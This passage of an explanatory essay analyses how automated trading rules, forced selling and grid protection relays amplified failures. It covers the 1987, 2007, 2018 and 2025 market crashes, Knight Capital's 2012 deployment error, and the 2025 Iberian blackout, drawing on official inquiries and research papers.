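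It is also hard to be sure that the five-second pause caused the recovery. Prices began to recover so soon after it that coincidence seems unlikely, and the regulators report that selling pressure eased and buying interest rose during the pause. But buyers might have returned anyway, since the price had already fallen more than 5 percent in under five minutes. Min and Borch add that trading halts on the New York Stock Exchange before the CME's pause did nothing to calm the market. The pause probably helped, but it was one success among several attempts, and exchanges and regulators had to design the later rules on that evidence.

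### System-level explanations

Min and Borch, who see the crash as a "normal accident" in Perrow's sense, emphasise a technical failure that accounts focused on the futures market mostly leave out. Computer problems at the New York Stock Exchange delayed its data by up to several seconds. Many trading programs paused, as designed, when they received the doubtful data. Meanwhile, brokers sent orders to the rival exchange Nasdaq, and the surge overwhelmed its systems. The confusion led more traders to stop trading.

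The CFTC and SEC did not think data delays were the main cause. But Min and Borch's reading explains the second half of the crash better than blaming a single order does. A firm that stops trading when prices look wrong protects itself and has little effect on the market. When many firms use similar rules, the same fall in prices removes many buyers at once. The regulators also drew this lesson, which is hard to see from inside any one firm.

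The theory does much less to explain why the crash happened on 6 May, since markets were just as tightly connected on 5 May. Min and Borch cite research that found about fourteen smaller flash crashes on an average trading day. This supports the claim that such events are normal, but it also means that almost all of them stop early. The theory does not identify what made this one grow, whereas the accounts of the selling rule and the missing buyers offer possible explanations.

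*From latent risk to market collapse* (Haynes, 2026) applies the Swiss Cheese Model from aviation safety, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. Haynes counts algorithmic controls, liquidity monitoring, circuit breakers, regulatory oversight and human intervention among the safeguards. On 6 May, the selling program had no price limit, and the existing market-wide circuit breakers never triggered. Traders who switched to manual trading could follow only some of their securities, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

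This list is more useful to a designer than the general warning that accidents are normal, because each hole suggests a particular repair, but it does not show which repair would have been enough. The image of separate slices can also mislead if it suggests that the holes line up by chance. Falling prices caused much of the surge in volume that overwhelmed the manual traders, and they had also shut down the automated systems those traders were replacing. Adding another safeguard that fails when prices fall quickly would have helped little, just as a third inertial unit running the same software would have done little for Ariane 5.

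## Which other trading failures came from wrong models?

The program behind the sale of 6 May 2010 treated heavy trading as a sign that there were many buyers. Many large investors made a similar mistake in October 1987, with far more money at stake.

### October 1987: portfolio insurance

Portfolio insurance was sold to pension funds and other institutions as a way to limit their losses, although no insurer backed it. A vendor's computer model, based on option pricing theory, calculated how to divide a portfolio between shares and cash at each level of the market. The client sold as prices fell and bought back as they rose, usually through index futures, which were quicker and cheaper to trade than a whole portfolio of shares. A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price. According to stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, an account by a former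 member of the government inquiry, portfolio insurance was appealing because its designers expected the losses from selling low and buying high to be smaller than the cost of a put option.

Portfolio insurance relied on clients being able to sell at each step for close to the last price. That was reasonable for a single fund. But the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash, estimated that $60 to $90 billion of shares were insured this way, an amount that had more than quadrupled during 1987. A typical model required sales of more than 20 percent of a portfolio after a 10 percent fall in the market. At that rate, a fund with $100 million of shares had to sell about $2 million for each 1 percent fall, and all the insured funds together had to sell at least $1.2 billion. This growth had made the feedback loop more than four times as strong, even if no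 client's formula had changed. Pension funds had also bought more shares because they expected to be able to sell quickly.

The market began to fall on Wednesday 14 October because of news of a larger trade deficit than investors had expected and a proposed tax law that would discourage company takeovers. By Friday's close it was down about 10 percent. Under their formulas, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, an adviser told one client to sell 70 percent of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could anticipate the backlog, so they sold first and hoped to buy back at lower prices.

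On Monday 19 October, the Dow Jones index fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. Portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, over 40 percent of futures volume excluding trades by the exchange's own market makers. Three of them also sold almost $2 billion of shares directly. As in 2010, arbitrage spread the fall from futures in Chicago to shares in New York.

Many shares did not open in the first hour, so the published index still included their Friday prices and made the futures look far too cheap. Some arbitrageurs ordered sales of shares on this basis, then found that they had sold at much lower prices than they expected. They rushed to buy futures to cover themselves, which helped set off an hour-long rally.

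### How much of the 1987 fall did the insurers cause?

The task force concluded that portfolio insurers played a leading part in the crash, alongside a few mutual funds and the traders who sold ahead of them. It said these investors had relied on an "illusion of liquidity", because the market could absorb limited sales but not sales by everyone at once. The CFTC (1988) rejected the theory that portfolio insurance and arbitrage had driven prices down in a spiral. In its view, the theory described at most a brief realignment of futures and share prices, which resulted from a change in what investors thought shares were worth.

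The timing on Monday gives the CFTC some support. The Dow lost almost 300 of its 508 points in the last hour and a quarter, yet insurers sold only about $660 million of futures in the last hour and a half of futures trading, roughly a ninth of their sales that day. London had also fallen 10 percent by midday, before New York opened. On Tuesday the Dow regained only 102 points, whereas a fall caused entirely by forced selling should mostly reverse once the selling stops. However, the insurers had not finished selling. The Presidential Task Force attributed the late fall partly to the breakdown of arbitrage, which left futures so far below share prices that the gap discouraged people from buying shares.

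On Tuesday, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped futures trading at 12:15 p.m., which kept most of the insurers from selling, and the Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When the futures reopened, the insurers resumed selling and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This suggests that futures trading was pushing shares down, but not that the insurers alone were responsible, because the halt also removed the alarming futures price from view and meant that buyers had to buy shares instead of futures.

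The insurers could have been dangerous without causing most of the fall. Suppose their $6 billion of sales on Monday caused a quarter of it, or about 5.7 percentage points. Each $1.2 billion of sales then lowered prices by about 1.1 percent, and their formulas would have required slightly more than $1.2 billion of further sales in response. If the insurers had kept up with the formulas, each round of selling would have been larger than the last. They actually sold only about $270 million for each 1 percent fall, so the feedback was much weaker. The one-quarter share is an assumption, but this rough calculation suggests that the insurers may have limited the damage by not following their model.

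### August 2007: funds that held the same positions

Market-neutral quantitative funds try to make money whether the market rises or falls. They buy shares that their models rate as cheap and sell short an equal value of shares rated as expensive, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. A general rise or fall in the market therefore affects both sides about equally. In the week of 6 August 2007, several of the most consistently profitable of these funds suffered unprecedented losses. By the following week, the press was reporting that they had lost between 5 and 30 percent for the month.

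The funds did not publish their trades, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought the previous day's losers and sold the previous day's winners:

position in a share = −(1/N) × (the share's return yesterday − the average return yesterday)

where N is the number of shares. If the average share rose 1 percent and one share fell 2 percent, the strategy bought that share in proportion to the difference of 3 points. It made money when such differences reversed, as they often did. It lost money when prices kept moving in the same direction, for instance because a large fund was selling its holdings over several days.

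The basic version held $1 of purchases and $1 of short sales for each $1 of capital, a leverage of 2:1. Khandani and Lo also calculated the returns at 8:1, which they considered more realistic.

| Day in August 2007 | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

At 8:1 leverage, the strategy lost about 25 percent in three days but, with returns compounded, was down only about 7 percent after the fourth. A fund that halved its positions on Thursday evening would have ended about 16 percent down, and one that closed them all would have stayed 25 percent down. Lenders' limits and the funds' own risk rules pushed managers towards these cuts, as in the earlier forced-sale calculation.

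Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund or trading desk quickly closed its positions, perhaps because losses on mortgage investments had led its lenders to demand more collateral. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases to close short positions raised the prices of shares that those funds had sold short. Those funds then reduced their positions, which moved prices further in the same direction.

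The funds resembled one another because they looked for patterns in the same historical data and often used the same commercial risk software. Their risk models incorrectly treated other funds' trading as noise. David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, such a day would not be expected even once in the lifetime of the universe, so several in a row are evidence that the model was wrong. The stock-picking models may have been sound, since prices rebounded sharply on Friday.

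Competition had made the funds more fragile. The simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007 as more money went into similar strategies. A fund with 2:1 leverage in 1998 would have needed almost 9:1 in 2007 to earn the same return. So each fund had more reason to borrow as more funds became likely to sell the same shares. The simulated strategy was barely affected in August 1998, when Russia's default caused heavy losses at funds that traded bonds. Khandani and Lo suggest that this was because fewer firms held both kinds of investment then, less capital was in these share strategies and the funds used less leverage.

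The evidence for a forced sale is indirect but fairly strong. The S&P 500 rose on both the 7th and the 8th, so a falling market cannot explain the first losses. The simulated losses were largest among medium-sized companies, where such funds probably did most of their trading, because the largest companies offered too little profit and the smallest were too hard to trade in bulk. The Friday rebound also fits a temporary shortage of buyers better than bad news about the companies. But Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, could not identify the first seller and warned that they might be "far off the mark".

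Khandani and Lo (2011) revised their timeline in a second paper, *What happened to the quants in August 2007? Evidence from factors and transactions data*, after finding two earlier liquidations in transaction data, on the mornings of 1 and 6 August. They concluded that the trouble had begun in July and that firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell had withdrawn capital from 8 August. This suggests that the losses of 8 and 9 August resulted more from general debt reduction, in a market that had lost some of its usual buyers, than from the direct effect of one sale.

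### 5 February 2018: products that had to buy volatility

The VIX index measures how much investors expect the S&P 500 to fluctuate over the next 30 days, based on option prices. Investors can't buy the index itself, but they can trade VIX futures or buy exchange-traded products that hold those futures. An inverse product gains when volatility falls, and a leveraged product multiplies gains and losses. *Is the tail wagging the dog?* (Maizels, 2018), a Bank of England staff article, reports that investors who bet on lower volatility multiplied their money about eightfold between 2013 and 2017.

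The issuers have to trade VIX futures every day to keep the exposure at its promised level. After volatility rises, the issuers of both inverse and leveraged products have to buy, although the products bet in opposite directions. The table shows why, using two products with assets of 100 each and a futures price that rises 20 percent.

| | Inverse product | Product with double exposure |
|---|---|---|
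| Futures position before the rise | −100 | 200 |
| Assets after the rise | 80 | 140 |
| Futures position after the rise | −120 | 240 |
| Position needed for the promised exposure | −80 | 280 |
| Futures the issuer must buy | 40 | 40 |

A product that promises L times the daily return must buy futures worth L·(L − 1)·r times its starting assets after a rise of r. The factor L·(L − 1) is 2 for both products in the table and 0 for one that just holds futures. In *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, put the assets of the main leveraged and inverse products at about $4 billion at the end of 2017. With a factor of 2, they would have to buy about $80 million of futures after each 1 percent rise.

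These sums were small for the share market but large for VIX futures. Indexology Blog's *Decomposing Recent Volatility Events Part 2* (2018) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the products accounted for about 40 percent of all outstanding VIX futures. The rule for adjusting exposure assumed that issuers could buy what they needed near the end-of-day price, but their own purchases helped set that price.

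On 5 February, shares fell and the VIX rose before the issuers were due to trade. Other traders knew which way the issuers would have to trade and began bidding up the futures around 3:30 p.m., according to the BIS. The higher price increased the amount the issuers needed, and at 4:08 p.m. traders exchanged 115,862 contracts in a single minute, about a quarter of the market. The price of one-month futures rose 96 percent that day. Maizels reports estimates that the issuers needed to buy 120,000 to 250,000 contracts, or 55 to 110 percent of January's average daily volume.

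Most of the harm to investors came after normal trading hours. XIV, an inverse product, fell 14 percent during the regular session, according to *Historic Vol Spike Rattles 2 Inverse VIX ETPs*, and ended up losing 84 percent of its value. Its terms allowed the issuer to close it after a daily loss of 80 percent or more, and the issuer did so. The issuer had therefore allowed for such a loss, even though the trading rule made it more likely. Investors who expected another calm year because the previous five had been calm had a worse model than the issuer's.

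The BIS and Maizels disagree about whether the buying also pushed down share prices. The BIS says it did, because turning points in VIX futures came before those in E-mini futures and dealers who sold VIX futures to the issuers hedged by selling E-minis. Maizels sees no mechanical link between the issuers' purchases and share prices, and the Bank of England's market contacts told her that such effects were unusual. She also notes that after the spike the products held only about $2 billion, compared with $24 trillion for the S&P 500 companies.

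The dealers' hedging is a plausible link, and the value of all shares is a poor measure of how much selling the market could absorb within minutes. But the order of the turning points does not prove causation, since the same news may have reached one market first. The buying also peaked after the share market had closed, so the peak could not have caused that day's 4 percent fall in the S&P 500. Traders who bought earlier in anticipation might have contributed to the fall, but probably only to a small part of it.

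### 10 October 2025: forced closures in crypto markets

Perpetual futures track the price of a cryptocurrency and have no expiry date. A trader who puts up $1,000 of collateral can hold a position of $10,000 or more, and a 10 percent move against a $10,000 position wipes out the collateral. To avoid being left with the debt, the exchange closes the position before that point, which is called liquidation. If the trader had bet on a rise, the exchange has to sell, and the sale can push the price down towards the level that triggers the next trader's liquidation.

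On 10 October 2025, the US government announced large tariffs on Chinese imports and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Exchanges liquidated over $19 billion of leveraged positions within 24 hours, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026), which links to a consultancy's account of the crash. The total is uncertain because liquidations are easy to miscount. The trading records used in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) list each liquidation on both sides of the trade, so adding them up would count each one twice. Binance, one of the main exchanges, no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, according to *Where does the criticality live?* (2026).

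*Where does the criticality live?* calls the event a "collateral-depeg cascade", meaning that tokens used as collateral lost their usual link to the value of another asset. This can cause liquidations if the exchange's margin engine, the software that checks whether traders have enough collateral, values a token using only that exchange's price. Suppose a trader puts up 1,000 tokens that normally trade at $1, has lost $200 on a futures position and must keep at least $500 of net collateral. At the normal price, the trader has $800. If a burst of selling drives the token down to $0.60 on that exchange, the margin engine counts only $400 and closes the position, even if the token still trades near $1 elsewhere. If the exchange then sells the tokens too, their price there falls further, which can trigger liquidations for other traders who use them as collateral.

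The faulty assumption is that the local price measures what the collateral is worth. An average of prices from several exchanges would be harder for one local sale to distort. But that average could overstate what the exchange would recover by selling the tokens at once on its own market, so a margin engine also needs to limit how much of any one token it accepts.

### Automatic closing of profitable positions

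If an exchange cannot find enough buyers for a position it is liquidating, it may use auto-deleveraging. It closes the losing position against other traders' profitable positions on the opposite side, whether or not those traders want to get out. Exchanges including Binance and Hyperliquid used this measure widely on 10 and 11 October, according to reports cited in *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026). *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts the total at Hyperliquid at about $2.05 billion on 10 October. The closures came in waves within five minutes. The first wave mainly involved less widely traded coins, such as PUMP and FARTCOIN, and a later, larger wave mainly involved ether, solana, bitcoin and XRP.

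Auto-deleveraging can stop a cascade on one exchange, because the exchange no longer has to sell the losing position into a falling market, but it can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a market maker, a firm that routinely offers to buy and sell, owns 1,000 coins at $10 each and has protected itself by selling 1,000 perpetual futures on another exchange. When the price falls to $8, the firm loses $2,000 on the coins and gains $2,000 on the futures. If the exchange then closes the futures position because it is profitable, the next $2 fall costs the firm another $2,000 with nothing to offset it. The firm can protect itself only by selling the coins, selling new futures elsewhere or withdrawing its offers to buy.

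The market maker's model was wrong if it assumed that a profitable hedge would stay open as long as the firm wanted it. The firm could have checked that assumption, because Hyperliquid publishes its rules for these closures. But it could not easily have known how many other firms would lose their hedges in the same minutes. The $2.05 billion figure covers the closed positions but not any selling that followed, so it does not show how much the lost hedges added to the fall.

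### What caused the October 2025 crash?

The tariff news, the collateral prices and the forced closures could each have contributed. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* compares seven crypto crashes and tests whether prices had begun to recover more slowly from small disturbances beforehand, as a feedback loop does when it nears instability. It finds no such slowdown before the October 2025 crash, so it classes the event as externally driven, but it states that this label describes a statistical pattern and does not establish a cause. The April 2025 crash also followed tariff news, but prices had begun to recover more slowly before it.

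The paper's subtitle describes the branching of liquidations as "subcritical", which means that each round is smaller on average than the one before. The total can still be large. If each dollar of liquidations leads to another 80 cents, an initial $1 billion grows to a total of $5 billion. On this reading, the news caused a large first shock and the leveraged positions multiplied it.

*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* dates the onset of the crash to 20:50 UTC, 26 minutes before the burst of automatic closures at Hyperliquid, so that burst cannot have started the crash. Similarly, if the collateral tokens lost their usual value only after futures prices had reached their lowest point, local pricing may have ruined individual traders without causing the main fall. More detailed liquidation records would help to settle this, but *Autodeleveraging* (2025) points out that there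 has been little formal study of how perpetual-futures exchanges hold up under high leverage.

### Knight Capital: a deployment error

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in August 2012 without making a comparable mistake about the market. According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a program called SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

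The new code reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. In July 2012, a technician failed to copy this code to one of the eight servers. When orders with that signal reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg started up and kept sending orders because it could no longer detect that the incoming orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded them as complete, but that information did not reach SMARS.

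In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up with unwanted purchases of about $3.5 billion and short sales of about $3.15 billion. Prices moved by more than 10 percent in 37 of the stocks, where Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Unlike the portfolio insurers' formulas, Power Peg did not respond to these price moves.

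Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails, starting at about 8:01 a.m., that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that acting on them could have prevented the loss. After trading began, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

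Knight's failure was a deployment error, because the seven correctly updated servers handled the same kind of order without trouble. The SEC also found that Knight had broken the agency's market access rule by failing to put adequate limits on the orders it sent.

Such limits would have worked without anyone understanding the fault. SMARS had no check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones, although 212 customer orders were producing almost 19,000 trades each. The unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute that morning, so at that rate an enforced limit would have taken effect within about a second. That limit might have been too tight for normal business, since the account held positions from several sources, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped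 the orders in less than a minute.

The same kind of limit can contain the damage from a wrong model, but stopping often does more harm. Blocking Knight's extra trades would not have harmed its customers, because Knight wanted none of those trades. A cap on a portfolio insurer's sales would have left its clients exposed to further losses, and an issuer of volatility products that stopped buying futures would no longer have provided the promised exposure. Those systems need an earlier limit, on how much money follows the strategy, because firms are already obliged to trade by the time prices are moving.

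## How did automatic controls help black out Spain and Portugal in 2025?

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. It was Europe's worst blackout in more than 20 years, and the first there caused by excessive voltage. Many of the machines involved followed their rules, as the issuers of volatility products did when they bought futures in a rising market. Solar and wind plants kept a fixed ratio between active and reactive power. Relays, which disconnect equipment when a measurement leaves its permitted range, protected individual plants but raised the voltage for the others.

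ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel, which published its final report on 20 March 2026. The panel's slides on its findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026), attribute the blackout to several interacting weaknesses.

### Voltage, active power and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a grid. On Spain's main lines it should stay near 400 kilovolts (kV). Active power, measured in megawatts (MW), does useful work such as turning a motor. Reactive power, measured in megavars (Mvar), is energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment. Equipment lowers the voltage nearby by absorbing reactive power and raises it by supplying reactive power.

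A power line's electric field supplies reactive power, while its magnetic field absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. Suppose a line supplies 100 Mvar and absorbs 100 Mvar. If the current falls by 30 percent and the voltage stays the same, the line absorbs only 49 Mvar and so adds a net 51 Mvar to the grid. Lightly loaded lines therefore tend to raise the voltage.

### Measures against the oscillations

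Voltage in Spain had been fluctuating noticeably since 10:30 that morning. At 12:03, power flows began to oscillate about 0.6 times a second. POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that the panel traced this to unstable power electronics in southern Spain. A slower oscillation followed at 12:19, in which distant parts of the European grid swung against each other about once every five seconds.

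Operators noticed both oscillations in time to act. They reduced exports to France, set a direct-current link between Spain and France to carry constant power, and reconnected lines within Spain. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) reports 11 reconnected lines. It estimates that the damping of the first oscillation rose from almost zero to about 6 percent by 12:08, and the oscillation died out.

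EPRI, an American research institute, gives a less favourable assessment in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). It found damping close to zero during the oscillations and argues that the measures treated symptoms without removing the cause. The two estimates may cover different moments, but the second oscillation lends some support to EPRI's argument.

The measures also raised the voltage. Reconnected lines supplied more reactive power, and lower exports left some lines with less current. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. By 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and the voltage was below 420 kV, within Spain's permitted range, but the grid had less protection against a further rise.

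### From the first rise to the collapse

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW; smaller wind and solar units lose another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects plants that were producing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants producing 727 MW disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants producing 928 MW disconnect in five provinces |
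| 12:33:19 | Generators in Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

The collapse was complete about 90 seconds after the voltage began to rise and about 30 seconds after the first large disconnection. By 12:33:18, Spain had lost just over 2.5 gigawatts of generation, roughly a tenth of the power it was using.

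The general mechanism is better established than the details, including why each plant disconnected. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier factual report, notes that the change in frequency implies a loss of more than 1,100 MW in the third disconnection, not 928 MW. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that some plant owners had no fault recordings and that many clocks did not agree closely enough to establish the exact order of events.

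### The fixed ratio of reactive to active power

Under a Spanish decree of 2014, according to Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, solar and wind plants could support the voltage only through a fixed power factor. This setting fixes the ratio of reactive to active power. For a plant that absorbs reactive power,

reactive power absorbed = active power × tan(arccos(power factor))

*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates that the 500 MW reduction cut reactive power absorption by about 100 Mvar. This assumes a power factor of 0.98, at which a plant absorbs about 0.2 Mvar for each megawatt it produces. The figure is illustrative because not every plant had the same power factor.

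The ratio contains no term for voltage, so these plants absorbed less reactive power as their output fell, even though the voltage was rising. A plant that controlled voltage would have absorbed more. The lines carrying the plants' power also absorbed less because they carried less current. The rule causes little trouble while output is steady, which may be why it lasted so long. The plants followed the rule correctly, but it was a mis-specified model, so better maintenance or more reliable software would not have helped.

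A disconnection has the same effect, but it removes all of the plant's absorption at once. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar before they disconnected. That is more than the illustrative figure for the whole 500 MW reduction, even though the disconnection removed less active power.

### Relays that spread the failure

Each disconnection raised the voltage at other plants, and their relays then disconnected them too. Whether such a sequence continues depends on how much each disconnection raises the voltage and how close together the relay settings are. Suppose five plants each absorb 100 Mvar, every 100 Mvar lost raises the voltage by 3 kV, and each relay disconnects its plant when the voltage reaches the relay's setting.

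| Relay settings (kV) | Voltage after each round, starting at 430 kV | Plants lost |
|---|---|---|
| 430, 432, 434, 436, 438 | 433, 436, 442, 445 | 5 |
| 430, 434, 438, 442, 446 | 433 | 1 |

In both rows, every relay works as its owner intended. Only the first row shows a cascade, because each plant's disconnection pushes the voltage past the next relay's setting. Each relay is designed to protect its own plant's equipment, without accounting for how disconnecting that plant affects others. Some trading halts have the same flaw.

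Many relays in Spain also acted too early. The trade publication Digital Substation reports at least ten disconnections that broke the requirements. Some plants disconnected instantly, although a short delay would have let a brief voltage rise pass. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) adds that some plant owners had set the relays to trip below the legal limits. Unlike the fixed power factor, these settings were wrong, and inspections could have found them.

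Other relays measured the voltage in a different place from the grid operator, so they could trip while the operator's reading looked acceptable. When the Granada transformer disconnected, its 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, only 4.5 percent above nominal. The voltage on its 220 kV side depended on the transformer's winding ratio. If that ratio had made the 220 kV side run another 5.5 percent high, that side would have been about 10 percent above nominal, enough to trigger many overvoltage relays. The 5.5 percent figure is only an illustration, and the actual ratio may have differed.

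In *The Race between Protection and Control*, Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha (2026) simulated how fast other controls must act to prevent a cascade. In one test grid, the loss of some demand raised the voltage at one plant above its relay's limit. With a relay delay of 0.16 seconds and no corrective action, that plant disconnected and nine more followed. When plants absorbed an extra 48 Mvar of reactive power, the voltage fell and the relay reset after 0.13 seconds, so none disconnected.

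Across 108 simulated disturbances on four grids, such corrections prevented all 1,363 disconnections that otherwise occurred with relay delays of 0.16 seconds and one second. They could not keep some plants connected if the relays acted within 20 milliseconds, because even the fastest control took that long to respond. Albustami and colleagues chose grids with small voltage margins, so the number of disconnections is a poor guide to a typical day. Their method also needs accurate relay data. A small error in the estimated voltage at a relay can change the reactive power required as much as a change in the relay's delay can.

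### Limits, reactors and conventional plants

Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, while the usual European limit is 420 kV. According to POWER, generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. A relay that met the rules could therefore disconnect its plant at the highest permitted grid voltage, or 5 kV above it. With a grid limit of 420 kV, the margin between that limit and disconnection would have been at least 15 kV.

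Conventional plants, such as gas and nuclear stations, were supposed to absorb reactive power according to targets. The rules required them to meet those targets at least 75 percent of the time, and ENTSO-E found that some did not. The rules also did not specify how quickly a plant had to respond, and plants faced no penalty for missing their targets. Even full compliance would not have guaranteed help during the 90-second collapse, because a plant could miss its target a quarter of the time and still comply.

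Shunt reactors could have absorbed much of the excess, but operators had to switch them manually. At 12:32, only about 58 percent of the Spanish reactor capacity was connected. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's conclusion that manual control was too slow in the last 38 seconds and that only automatic voltage control could have limited the rise. *Assessment of the N-1 voltage security of a future Nordic energy system* (2026) notes that Sweden has automatic switching for extreme voltages, and that the panel considered the lack of such switching in Spain an important factor.

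Official definitions of an emergency also assumed slower events. According to a section of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above nominal for only 16 seconds. European incident rules count an overvoltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so this one did not qualify, even though it had helped disconnect the plants.

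The last automatic defence was load shedding, which disconnects customers when the frequency falls. It is designed for cases where the main problem is too little generation. It worked as intended on 28 April, but disconnecting customers also reduces the current in the lines, which can raise the voltage. EPRI warns that load shedding can make an overvoltage worse. The panel recommended new defence plans to handle fast voltage changes.

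### Why the security calculations found no problem

Grid operators routinely test whether their system meets the N-1 criterion, which requires it to stay within its limits after losing any one line, transformer or generator. Digital Substation reports that the Spanish system passed all the operators' coordinated calculations on the morning of the blackout.

One reason is that Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, calculated its daily generation plans by "always assuming" that plants complied with their technical obligations. It acknowledged this in June 2025 (*The SO presents its report*, 2025).

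That assumption can hide a problem. Suppose ten plants should each absorb 100 Mvar but absorb only 70, and the grid needs 650. The calculation predicts that if one plant is lost, the other nine will still absorb 900 Mvar, so the grid passes the test. The ten plants actually absorb 700 Mvar, which is enough, but nine would absorb only 630. Until a plant is lost, the grid works normally, and operators can detect the error only by comparing the absorption they requested with what they received. pv magazine reports that operators in the 2025 blackout had no real-time display of that difference.

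That morning, Red Eléctrica used a similar calculation to decide whether to replace a power station in Andalusia. The station had become unavailable the evening before, and another had replaced it overnight. After assessing the grid's security, Red Eléctrica concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. If the assessment assumed that other plants would meet their reactive power targets, it probably overstated the margin.

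Albustami and Taha identify further omissions in standard calculations, which usually predict the voltage on transmission lines after the grid has settled. These calculations do not include the relays inside plants, the voltages those relays measure or how quickly they act. A calculation can therefore predict an acceptable final voltage that the grid never reaches because plants disconnect first. Grid operators also could not see most rooftop solar systems, some of which disconnected as the voltage rose.

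The calculations could also become outdated. According to EPRI, operators made more than 100 manual switching changes that morning, while automated assessments typically run every five or ten minutes. EPRI also notes that nobody has documented which tools the Spanish control room had or how well they worked.

Red Eléctrica described the events as far beyond the N-1 criterion. Several plants did disconnect, but this defence is incomplete because a security test should predict when losing one plant will cause another to disconnect. However, the 500 MW reduction came before any large disconnection, and 19 seconds passed between the disconnections in Granada and Badajoz. Even a test that included the relays might therefore not have predicted the collapse from the loss of one transformer.

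Albustami and Taha developed a test that includes relays and their delays. In simulations, it identified every event that caused a second disconnection within the relays' time window, and no plant it classified as safe then disconnected. One of the simulated grids reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout, but it was not a model of the Spanish grid. Practical use would require reliable data on relay settings, and the panel found that these settings often differed from the requirements.

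### Earlier warnings from California and Texas

Investigations in the United States had already shown that plants could disconnect for reasons missing from planning models. In August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused short circuits on transmission lines, and solar plants lost almost 1,200 MW of output. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the continent's grids, found that the plants' inverters had disconnected about 700 MW because they calculated a frequency below 57 cycles per second, although the true value stayed close to 60.

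An inverter calculates frequency from the timing of the voltage wave, and a short circuit can suddenly shift that timing. At 60 cycles per second, each cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds. If a shift delays the end of one cycle by one millisecond, a formula that uses only that cycle gives 56.6 cycles per second. The voltage measurement is correct, but the formula is accurate only when the wave is smooth. If the inverter waited several more cycles before disconnecting, the reading would recover.

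Near Odessa, Texas, faults in May 2021 and June 2022 caused solar plants to lose about 1,100 and 1,700 MW. NERC found that the models plant owners gave grid planners could not reproduce much of the plants' behavior. A planner who simulated the same faults with those models would have expected the plants to keep running. This is a harder problem than the one with Spain's reactive power targets, because a plant can meet every requirement in simulation and still behave differently during a real fault. The second Odessa event also shows that such an error can be found but not corrected in time.

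### Renewables and the dispute over responsibility

The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the blackout intensified a political argument over Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants. The panel criticised how renewable plants controlled reactive power and when they disconnected, but did not treat solar or wind energy itself as the cause. This distinction seems right because the rules required the fixed power factor, though it does not excuse owners who set their relays incorrectly.

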